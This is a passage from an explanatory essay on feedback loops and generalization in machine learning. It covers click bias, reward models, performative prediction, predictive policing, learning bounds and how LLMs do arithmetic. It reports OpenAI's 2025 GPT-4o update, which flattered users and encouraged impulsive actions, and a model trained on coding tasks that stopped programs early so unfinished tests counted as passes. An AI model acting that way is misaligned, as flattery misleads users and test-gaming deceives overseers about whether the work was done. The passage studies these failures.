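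"Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback" reports a test of this correction on a working search engine for scientific articles. Researchers swapped results between positions for a week to estimate how likely users were to look at each position, relative to the top one. The estimate fell to about 0.12 for the lowest positions, so the correction counted one click there as about eight. They then trained one ranking system with the correction and one without it on the same three weeks of clicks, and showed users lists that mixed results from both. Users clicked more of the corrected system's results on 95 queries, more of the uncorrected system's on 60, and equally many of each on 102. In simulations, the uncorrected system hardly improved with more clicks. It did better than the corrected system when there were very few clicks, because a handful of heavily weighted clicks can distort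 the corrected system's ranking.

The evidence from Baidu, a much larger Chinese search engine, is less encouraging. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested several corrections on Baidu's data and found a clear position bias. The corrections reliably improved predictions of which results people would click, but they did not consistently improve the rankings as judged by experts. The choice of input features and of the formula for measuring ranking errors made a much bigger difference.

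This partly depends on whether experts or users are the better judges of relevance. Experts have to guess what somebody meant by a query, whereas a click comes from the person who typed it. But clicks have other biases. For example, people may click the top result because they trust the engine, and dividing by the chance of looking doesn't correct for that. The correction also needs good estimates of where people look, and *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) points out that companies cannot always run live experiments to get them. Weighting also can't help a result that nobody ever sees, because it gets no clicks.

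### Learning what human raters like

Developers of language models can't easily write a formula for a good answer, so they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. This is a reward model. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score *R* so that

*P*(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))

The same S-shaped curve that turned a credit score into a probability turns the difference between two answers' scores into the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first. If the answers score 2.0 and 1.2, that chance is 69%. The language model then writes answers, and the developers adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

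The reward model's training data records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. If the preferred answers tend to be longer or have more headings, the reward model can lower its error by scoring answers higher for length or headings. The language model can then raise its score by writing longer answers with more headings, whether or not they are better.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing only the surface of the preferred answer, such as its formatting, wordiness or tone. Suppose the two answers above score 2.0 and 1.2, and removing the first answer's headings reduces its score to 1.1. The reward model now prefers the second answer, although neither answer's content has changed. The researchers found that such edits often changed the difference in scores greatly and sometimes reversed the preference.

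They also measured how often the better answer got the higher score in a standard set of comparisons. A small reward model trained in the usual way was right in 91.3% of the easy cases but only 41.3% of the hard ones, where surface features are a poor guide. They then gave less weight during training to examples where surface edits changed the score a lot. This reduced the reliance on surface cues and raised the small model's result on the hard cases to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. A larger model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%.

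Length and formatting can reflect quality, since a long answer may be better because it covers more. Liu, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may accidentally remove something useful. Still, a reward model that scores an answer higher only because of its headings is a poor guide to quality.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

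The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI had often found these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

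The new version did generally well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI chose to follow the positive numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

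The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a release.

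OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that trained the same model without the thumbs-up data, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from that data alone. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The trial with users was also a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If people reward flattery during training, they are likely to reward it in the trial too.

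Automatic scoring also has loopholes. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained on programming tasks and rewarded when its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to make the program stop before all the tests had run, which the scoring software counted as success. A model that explores many approaches is more likely to find a loophole by chance, and once the loophole earns a full reward, training makes the model use it more often.

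### Predictions that change the outcome

A system's actions can change the outcome it is trying to predict, as well as which results it sees and how it scores them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. Predictions that influence their own outcomes in this way are called performative.

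Banks and other users of predictive models often deal with changes in their data by retraining on the latest records. In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, *θ* stands for a model's settings, *D*(*θ*) for the data that result from using it, and ℓ for its error on a case *Z*. A model *θ*\* is a stable point if

*θ*\* = arg min over *θ* of the average of ℓ(*Z*; *θ*), for cases *Z* from *D*(*θ*\*)

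A model is stable if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would. Retraining it on that data gives the same model again.

The arithmetic in their biased coin example also works for a simplified loan market. Suppose half of all borrowers have missed a payment before. If predictions had no effect, 70% of these borrowers and 30% of the others would default. The bank predicts a risk of 0.5 + *θ* for the first group and 0.5 − *θ* for the second, and sets interest rates accordingly. These rates change the true default rate to 0.7 + 0.2*θ* for the first group and 0.3 − 0.2*θ* for the second.

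The old data give *θ* = 0.2, so the bank predicts that 70% of the first group will default. Once it sets interest rates on this basis, 74% default. The bank retrains and predicts 74%, and the default rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, both the prediction and the default rate settle at 75%. The model now looks perfectly calibrated, and a test on new loans would confirm it, but five of those 75 percentage points result from the interest rates the bank set using its own predictions.

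A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest error. The average squared difference between prediction and outcome is 0.1875 for the stable model, but a lower 0.1833 for a model with *θ* = 1/3. This second model predicts that 83.3% of the first group will default, when only 76.7% do. By this measure, the bank would do best by making risky borrowers even riskier, because the exaggerated predictions push the two groups' default rates further towards 100% and 0%, which makes individual outcomes easier to guess.

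Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model and the error function is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, like a bowl. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, the stable points are also close to the model with the smallest error. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general they can be far from that model. They develop methods for finding the smallest-error model directly, but the loan example shows why a bank's customers might not want the bank to use these methods.

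### Police patrols and crime records

In the loan example, a model's effect depends only on its current settings. But when a system learns mainly from places it has already chosen to visit, its early choices can have permanent effects. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues study software that uses records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols. Officers discover crimes where they patrol, and these discoveries go into the records.

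Their model has two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one officer. An urn holds a ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day works as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose first that the officer is equally likely to discover a crime in either neighbourhood. If 60% of the balls are black, the officer goes to B on 60% of days and makes 60% of the discoveries there. The records match the patrols, so the share has no tendency to return to 50%. The long-run share depends on the balls at the start and on early luck. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every possible long-run split is equally likely.

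Now suppose a visit to A discovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If half the balls are black, the chance that the next new ball is black is 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%. When the share of black balls reaches 60%, that chance is

(0.6 × 0.11) / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 62.3%

The new balls always include a higher share of black than the urn already holds, so the share of black keeps rising. In the long run, the officer spends practically all the time in B, while a fair division by crime rates would send about 52% of patrols there. The error comes from counting B's crime rate twice, first through the discoveries and again through the extra patrols they bring.

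Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't require an officer to be nearby. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. By those estimates, 56.7% of patrols should go to the first area. When the simulation used only crimes discovered by officers, it ended up sending every patrol there. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, their formula gives about 60%. But this assumes that reports reflect the true crime rates in both areas, and the researchers note considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

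"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes a correction similar to the one for clicks. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With a share *x* of patrols going to A and crime rates *λ*ₐ and *λ*ᵦ, the chance of counting a new crime is then *x* × *λ*ₐ × (1 − *x*) for A and (1 − *x*) × *λ*ᵦ × *x* for B. Both contain *x* × (1 − *x*), so the software counts new crimes in proportion to the crime rates. In a simulation of PredPol, a program the Los Angeles police used at the time, filtering the input data in a similar way made the predictions fluctuate around the correct division instead of varying wildly from run to run. The paper warns that the correction may fail if discovered and reported crimes do not reflect true crime rates.

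This is strong evidence that such a loop can arise even when officers record every discovery accurately, but it comes from a mathematical model and simulations, which don't measure the size of the effect in any real city. The 2025 GPT-4o update is field evidence that user feedback can help make a deployed system behave worse. That problem was easier to notice than a patrol loop would be, because people could read the flattering answers for themselves. A police department that keeps finding crime where its software sends officers may take this as proof that the software works.

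### Making some choices at random

One way to address these worries is for a system to keep testing its estimates with random actions. In the urn model, an officer who visited a randomly chosen neighbourhood each day would learn the true crime rates. Li and colleagues argue that a record of randomly chosen actions can also be used to evaluate any bandit algorithm before deployment. Suppose a site shows one of ten articles at random, and a new algorithm would have chosen the third. The site can evaluate that choice using only the occasions when it showed the third article, which are a fair sample because the article was chosen at random. A system that usually follows its best estimate can still make a small share of its choices at random for this purpose, as long as it records how likely each choice was.

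Exploration leaves some people worse off, though. A reader who sees a dull headline loses very little. But a lender that wants to learn about the applicants it would normally refuse has to approve some loans it expects to fail, which may leave those borrowers in debt. Random patrols take officers away from places where residents may need them more.

Random choices also correct only some of these errors. They would show how often people click on item B when it's at the top of the list, but not whether the page was useful to them. If OpenAI showed users flattering and frank answers at random, it could measure more precisely how much people like flattery, but it wouldn't learn which answers were good for them. A bank that approves applicants at random but charges the risky ones more will still see the defaults that its own interest rates cause. To measure that effect, it would have to vary the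 rate at random among borrowers with the same predicted risk.

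## Why should a rule that fitted past data hold for new cases?

A training procedure keeps a rule because it worked on past cases, but the people who deploy the rule need it to work on future ones. Past success does not guarantee this, because many different rules can fit the same data and still give different results on new cases.

### Many rules fit the same data

Most people would continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, because each number is double the one before. But the same five numbers also appear when every pair of points on a circle is joined with a straight line. The largest number of regions the lines can cut the circle into is 1 for one point, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 as points are added, but it is 31 for six points.

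In fact, any number can come next. Consider the formula

2ⁿ⁻¹ + *c* × (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5)/120

The formula agrees with doubling for the first five numbers because one of the brackets is always zero. The sixth number is 32 + *c*, where *c* can be any number.

Philosophers call this the problem of induction. In machine learning, the five numbers are the training data and the sixth is a new case. All of these rules have a training error of zero, so the data can't decide between them. Whatever makes a learning method choose one over the others is called its inductive bias. Some methods exclude certain rules completely. Graham's spam filter weighed each word separately, so it could never learn that two harmless words are suspicious together. Other methods only favour some rules over others. A decision tree can express almost any rule, but the program that builds it favours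 questions that work well on their own.

### No free lunch

Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes eight kinds of applicant, and each kind either always repays or always defaults. The lender's records cover five kinds, and the other three could turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. If all eight ways are equally likely, every rule for predicting those three kinds gets 1.5 of them right on average, the same as tossing a coin. This includes a rule that predicts the opposite of what similar applicants did.

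This is a small version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that every model does equally well on average if all possible data sets are equally likely (Wilson, 2025, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*).

The theorem is correct, but it makes the extreme assumption that unseen cases are equally likely to turn out in any way. This makes learning impossible, because the known cases then carry no information about the unseen ones. In nearly all the worlds that the theorem averages over, an applicant's outcome has nothing to do with the outcomes of people in almost identical circumstances. Real data have more structure. Photographs contain edges and surfaces, sentences follow a grammar, and borrowers with similar finances tend to have similar trouble repaying. Wilson argues that real data and neural networks both tend towards patterns with short descriptions, and that this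 is why one type of network can do well on very different problems.

The theorem still shows that no method can learn without an inductive bias, and that a bias which helps with one problem can hurt with another. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, accept this but point out that more modest guarantees are possible. A theorem can show that a lender's rule will probably perform about as well on new cases as it did on past records, although no theorem can show that the lender's candidate rules include a good one.

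### A guarantee for a limited set of rules

Suppose the lender fixes a finite set of |*H*| rules before looking at the data, then uses *m* training examples to choose one. A rule's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Schapire and Ramaswamy's lecture notes, *COS 511* (2018), link these errors in two steps.

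Start with a single rule, chosen without looking at the data. Measuring its training error is like polling *m* random voters, and a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading such a poll can be. The probability that the two errors differ by more than *ε* is at most

2*e*^(−2*mε*²)

But the lender will pick a rule because it did well, and with many rules to choose from, one may have done well by luck. The probability that at least one rule has a misleading training error is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 2|*H*|*e*^(−2*mε*²). The Bonferroni correction for false discoveries relies on the same addition. Now set this total equal to *δ*, the risk we are willing to accept, and solve for *ε*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every rule in the set satisfies

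true error ≤ training error + √((ln|*H*| + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*m*)

A program that stores its rule in 20 bits can choose from 2²⁰ rules, or about a million. With *δ* = 0.05, ln|*H*| is 13.86 and ln(2/*δ*) is 3.69. For 10,000 examples, the margin is √(17.55/20,000) = 0.030, or 3 percentage points. If the chosen rule gets 5% of the training examples wrong, the lender can be 95% confident that the rule's true error is at most 8%. With 100 examples, the margin is √(17.55/200) = 0.296, or about 30 points, and the upper bound on the true error rises to about 35%.

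The margin grows slowly with the number of rules searched, because the formula uses the logarithm of that number. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 points for a single rule fixed in advance, 3.0 for a million rules and 4.0 for a trillion. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the general lesson that searching a broad set of rules does little harm as long as the set contains a good one.

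The most important assumption is that the training examples and the new cases come independently from the same distribution. Without it, the training data are no longer a representative sample of the new cases, and the formula no longer applies. A lender breaks this assumption if it trains on last year's applicants and then starts advertising to students. The assumption also fails when the examples are not independent. If 10,000 records are 100 monthly payments from each of 100 borrowers, the lender may have learned little more than it would from 100 examples.

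As with the Bonferroni correction, |*H*| has to include every rule the lender could have chosen, even those it might invent after seeing the data. The *δ* allows for unlucky samples. Up to one training sample in twenty may be misleading, and the lender can't tell from its sample whether it is one of them. The formula holds even if the world is complicated and none of the rules is good. If all million rules are bad, their training errors will probably be high, and the lender will notice.

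Many models have settings that can take any value, which makes the set of rules infinite. Theorists then replace the number of rules with the set's capacity, a measure of how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that such a guarantee holds for every possible distribution only if the set's capacity is finite. The number of adjustable settings is a poor measure of capacity. For example, the family of curves sin(*αx*) has only one setting, *α*, but infinite capacity.

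### Networks that memorised random labels

Neural networks seemed to contradict this account. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. If each weight takes 32 bits, the finite-class formula gives a margin of more than 1,900 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. Yet the network classified 89.05% of the test images correctly, and 85.75% when trained without two common techniques for preventing overfitting.

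One possible explanation was that training reaches only a small, simple part of this enormous set of rules. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave every training image a random label, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck", and trained the same network in the same way. The labels no longer had any relation to the images for the network to learn. It still fitted 100% of the training labels, but got 9.78% of the test images right, about as many as guessing would. A larger network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

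Training can therefore reach rules that fit almost any labels. If a bound on the gap between training and test error depends only on the set of reachable rules, it must also hold for the random labels, where the gap was 90 percentage points. The bound therefore can't be lower than 90 points for the real labels, where the gap was only 14.

The researchers also randomised only some of the labels. The network again fitted all the labels, learning the remaining pattern and memorising the noise, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

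Developers can measure how well a finished model works by testing it on 10,000 images that they kept out of training. Because they are testing a single rule, the margin of error is only 1.4 percentage points. Such a test could show, without any theory, that the network worked on real photographs, but it could not explain why the network did so well.

### Charging more for complicated rules

The finite-class bound divides the risk *δ* equally among all the rules, but it doesn't have to. Before seeing the data, we can give each rule *h* its own share, *P*(*h*), as long as the shares add up to no more than 1. Webb did something similar when he set different thresholds for different parts of a search. The bound then becomes

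true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*m*)

The larger a rule's share, the narrower its margin, however many other rules there are. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that equal shares give essentially the textbook bound again. The shares don't have to reflect the truth about the world, because a poor choice only makes the margin wider.

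One option is to give larger shares to rules with shorter descriptions. If a rule takes *b* bits to store, its share can be about 2⁻ᵇ, which makes ln(1/*P*(*h*)) about 0.69*b*. For a neural network, *b* can be the size of the trained model's file after compression. If someone can compress a network trained on the 50,000 photographs to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, its margin is about 24 points. Nobody could compress a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels that far, because each label takes 3.3 bits. Its file needs at least about 166,000 bits, which makes the margin at least 107 points. The bound can therefore be informative for real labels, but it is vacuous for random ones because the margin exceeds 100 points.

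Wilson reports that he and his colleagues used compression to derive an upper bound on the error rate for CIFAR-10. With at least 95% probability, a network with millions of weights gets at most 16.6% of new images wrong. They first had to compress the network into far fewer numbers, but Wilson says that compressed networks often perform nearly as well.

PAC-Bayes bounds cover a spread of rules instead of a single one. Suppose 1,024 of the 2²⁰ rules fit equally well, and we pick one of them at random for each prediction. Specifying one rule takes 20 bits, but specifying the group takes only 10, because it makes up 1/1,024 of the set. The bound then applies to the group's average error. In a neural network, the group could be many slightly different settings of the weights. If small changes to the weights hardly affect the error, we don't need to specify the weights precisely.

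### Why training finds simple rules

These bounds don't explain why training should find a compressible rule when the network could memorise the data instead. A very small model that multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results offers a clue. Suppose its only training example has both features equal to 1 and a target of 2. The weights (1, 1) fit this example perfectly, but so do (101, −99). For a new case with features 1 and 0.9, the first pair predicts 1.9 and the second predicts 11.9.

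If we train this model the same way as the credit score, both weights start at zero and grow together until they reach (1, 1). This pair has the smallest sum of squares of any that fits, though nobody programmed the training to look for small weights. Zhang and colleagues show that this kind of training leads to a solution with small weights in linear models generally.

This also helps to explain double descent. As a model gets larger, test error first falls because the model can capture more of the real pattern, then rises as it starts to fit noise, and often falls again once the model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. The traditional picture leaves out this second fall. When a model is only just large enough to fit every example, very few settings do so, and matching the noisy examples may require extreme weights. A larger model has many settings that fit, and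 training can end at one with small weights. The second fall may partly depend on how researchers measure size. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Curth and others argued that it disappears for several simpler methods with a better measure, but did not examine deep networks.

Wilson argues that none of this is peculiar to deep learning. He traces double descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces it in a linear model. He also fits a polynomial with powers up to *x*¹⁵⁰, adding a penalty of 2ʲ*w*² for a weight *w* on *x*ʲ, so higher powers are penalised more heavily. This model finds a reasonable curve when the data have a pattern, but it can also fit pure noise, as Zhang's network did. In another test, he compares a penalised polynomial with powers up to *x*¹⁵ with an unpenalised one and a simple quadratic. The penalised version does at least as well as the others on three problems,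 for every amount of data. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. It excludes no rule, but the model uses a complicated one only if the data require it.

Wilson also doubts that the training procedure is the main reason networks generalise. Other researchers have tried random weights until they found some that fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This suggests that far more of the weight settings that fit produce simple rules than complicated ones. He acknowledges that it is still an open question why larger networks tend to learn more compressible rules.

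Researchers have extended these bounds to language models, but had to adapt them because the tokens in a text are not independent and the usual measure of next-token error has no upper limit. Wilson reports informative bounds for models with billions of weights, and some of these bounds become tighter as models grow.

### An objection to simplicity

People often describe this preference for simple rules as Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to this description because the finite-class bound favours small sets of rules, whether or not the rules are simple. It gives a million bizarre rules, each a thousand pages long, the same margin as a million short ones. According to the newer accounts, an individual rule generalises because it is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that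 establishes this without a further assumption about the problem.

They add that simplicity depends on the language used to describe a rule. In a language that had a single symbol for the circle puzzle and none for doubling, 31 could be the simplest way to continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Wilson answers that a program for translating between two programming languages is typically kilobytes long at most, so the choice of language can't change a description's length by more than that. This answer is good for a language model trained on terabytes of text, but much weaker for a model trained on 50,000 photographs, where 1,000 bytes already weaken the guarantee by 24 points.

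Compression bounds apply to individual rules and hold whether or not the world is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that they are tight only if some compressible rule fits the data. Wilson is therefore right that a low training error and a small file can certify a model without any new theory. But the low error and small size don't explain why such a small file can distinguish cats from trucks. That depends on what photographs are like, and perhaps on how people collected and sorted them.

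The answer may also depend on the kind of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and others, who found that the bias toward simplicity in standard networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables, the usual form of a lender's records.

A short rule can also be very hard to find. Valiant gives the example of predicting whether certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, when the learner doesn't know which positions count. A compression bound would cover this short rule, but the time neural networks need to learn it grows exponentially with the number of positions.

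### What the guarantee covers

All these bounds limit average error on new cases from the training distribution. Two rules can have equally good bounds and still give different answers on cases from outside that distribution. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a language model works out nested arithmetic expressions step by step. If the result of an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, the model can learn to copy that result. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can be perfect on complete worked solutions like those in training and still fail when it has to solve one of the steps alone.

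The bounds also hold whether or not a rule reflects causes, so the weight Graham's spam filter gives bright red text can meet the same standard as a rule based on what the sender is trying to sell.

An average error rate can be very misleading for an individual. Suppose a lender's rule is wrong about 2% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones, who make up 5% of the total. Its overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, but a self-employed applicant faces a 40% risk of a wrong prediction. The lender could calculate a separate bound for the self-employed, but only about 500 of its 10,000 records would count towards it, so with a million candidate rules the margin would grow from 3 points to 13. Smaller groups have even wider margins, and for a group of one the margin is 296 points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

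For a language model, the guarantee applies to predicting text, so Valiant considers training and testing a sound basis for trusting the next word but not the content. Suppose most texts on the subject claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model that completes a sentence with this claim has predicted the text correctly but made a false statement. Training on more text of the same kind would make it more likely to repeat the mistake.

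The guarantee weakens further when the model writes at length. In next-token training, it continues existing texts, but in use, each token it produces is added to the text it has to continue, so it may soon be working from a passage unlike anything in its training data. Valiant notes that even for ordinary text, nobody has worked out which properties of natural language make it so learnable.

Valiant also observes that most recent language models can answer questions such as whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, without training on examples about Greek philosophers and kitchen appliances. He presumes that they combine rules they learned separately, such as those about when Aristotle lived and when coffee machines were invented. We can't tell from a bound on average next-token error how reliably a model combines such rules.

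## Do neural networks learn many small rules or general methods?

A guarantee about average error limits how often a network is wrong, but it doesn't show how the network gets its answers. A network that subtracts numbers could follow one procedure that works for any pair, or it could combine hundreds of rules of thumb that each cover some pairs. Both might do equally well on a test, but the rules might not cover some unusual cases. To find out which method a network uses, researchers have to examine the calculations inside it.

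### Three ways to test what a network computes

As an input passes through a network, each unit produces a number called its activation. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations. If a network reads "226 − 68 =" and a probe can predict 158 from the activations in a middle layer, that layer contains information about the answer.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The activations also carry traces of the input, so a probe may be able to detect that 226 is an even number although nothing later in the network depends on it. The link between the activations and the fact is only a correlation, like the link between red text and spam. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) likewise argues that probes locate information, but that finding out whether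 the model uses it takes an intervention.

One such intervention is ablation, in which researchers switch off part of the network by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. If the network then gets more subtractions wrong, that part was contributing. Activation patching is a more specific test, in which researchers run the network on two inputs and copy a part's activations from one run into the other. If copying them from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =" makes 38 more likely and 158 less likely, that part carries information that helps determine the answer. Both methods can show cause because researchers change one part and leave the rest of the network and its input alone.

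Switching off part of a network (ablation) or artificially changing it can still mislead researchers. Another part may take over from the one switched off, so an ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the part was unused. An artificial change can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. But asking a language model how it did a sum is no substitute for these experiments, since it may describe the method taught at school while computing the answer in another way.

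### Small rules for arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used all three methods on four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The researchers gave each model short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and one of the four basic operations. The model had to produce the answer as its next token, without writing out any steps. To locate the parts of each model responsible for the arithmetic, the researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

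These models are transformers, in which attention heads copy information between positions in the text and layers of neurons process the information at each position. The researchers first patched one component at a time and found that only a few attention heads mattered much. In Llama3-8B, three heads copied the first number, the operation and the second number to the final position. Probes could reliably read the answer only at that position, and only from the 16th of the model's 32 layers onwards, so the neurons in the later layers had to be producing it.

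The researchers then replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations. The circuit alone kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer relative to the highest-scoring answer. This doesn't mean it got 96% of sums right, because a correct answer can keep most of its score while another number scores higher.

Patching single neurons narrowed the circuit down further. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep the score high. When the researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, many showed a pattern that a person could describe:

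- A range, such as a result between 150 and 180.
- A remainder, such as a first number that is even.
- A pattern of digits, such as a number with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.
- Two identical numbers, which in subtraction favours the answer 0.
- A few unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7, which the researchers looked for only in division.

A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic. It counted a match if the heuristic predicted more than 60% of the sums that a neuron favoured most, so some neurons fit their descriptions only loosely.

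The subtraction 226 − 68 = 158 shows how such rules single out an answer. One real neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose one other neuron responds to results that end in 8, and another to results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, only 158 has both properties. Both can be found without computing the full answer. The last digits of 226 and 68 are enough to show that the result ends in 8. When divided by 3, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2, and 1 − 2 = −1, which is equivalent to a remainder of 2.

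The range contains 31 numbers. Three of them end in 8 (158, 168 and 178), and of those only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. The model adds up scores rather than crossing out candidates, much as Graham's spam filter adds up the evidence from words. Suppose each rule makes every number that fits it 100 times as likely. Of the numbers from 0 to 999, only 158 fits all three rules, while 44 fit two, 373 fit one and 582 fit none. The model would then give 158 a probability of 68%, and no other number more than 0.7%. If the remainder neuron failed to respond, 158, 168 and 178 would be equally likely.

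Llama3-8B's real mistakes seem to have a similar cause. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the sums it got wrong than on those it got right, even though more heuristics applied, on average, to the sums it got wrong. Nikankin and colleagues had expected that too few might apply.

Ablation confirmed that the heuristics contribute to the answers. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the sums it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced accuracy on other sums by less. The remaining accuracy is what we would expect if several heuristics support each answer. For each sum, the researchers then switched off neurons only from heuristics that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply.

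To see when the heuristics form, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic by that model's standards, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, the ones that would last accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. But the finished model gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B, so its training may not show how a model becomes good at arithmetic.

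The study is strong evidence that these four models answer short sums largely by combining partial rules. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns people recognise. They also point out that all four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. School methods work digit by digit, so a model that reads each digit separately might do subtraction differently.

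### A general method for adding on a clock

Small networks can learn a method that covers every case. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than a full turn. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

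The finished network turns each number into an angle on a circle. At the simplest setting, 100 becomes 318.6° and 50 becomes 159.3°. Adding these and subtracting a full turn leaves 117.9°, which is the angle for 37. The network does this with sines and cosines, using identities such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by

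cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This score is 1, the highest value possible, when *c* is correct.

One value of *k* isn't enough, because some wrong answers also score close to 1. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 with *k* = 14, but −0.990 with *k* = 35. The network uses five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets about 1.4.

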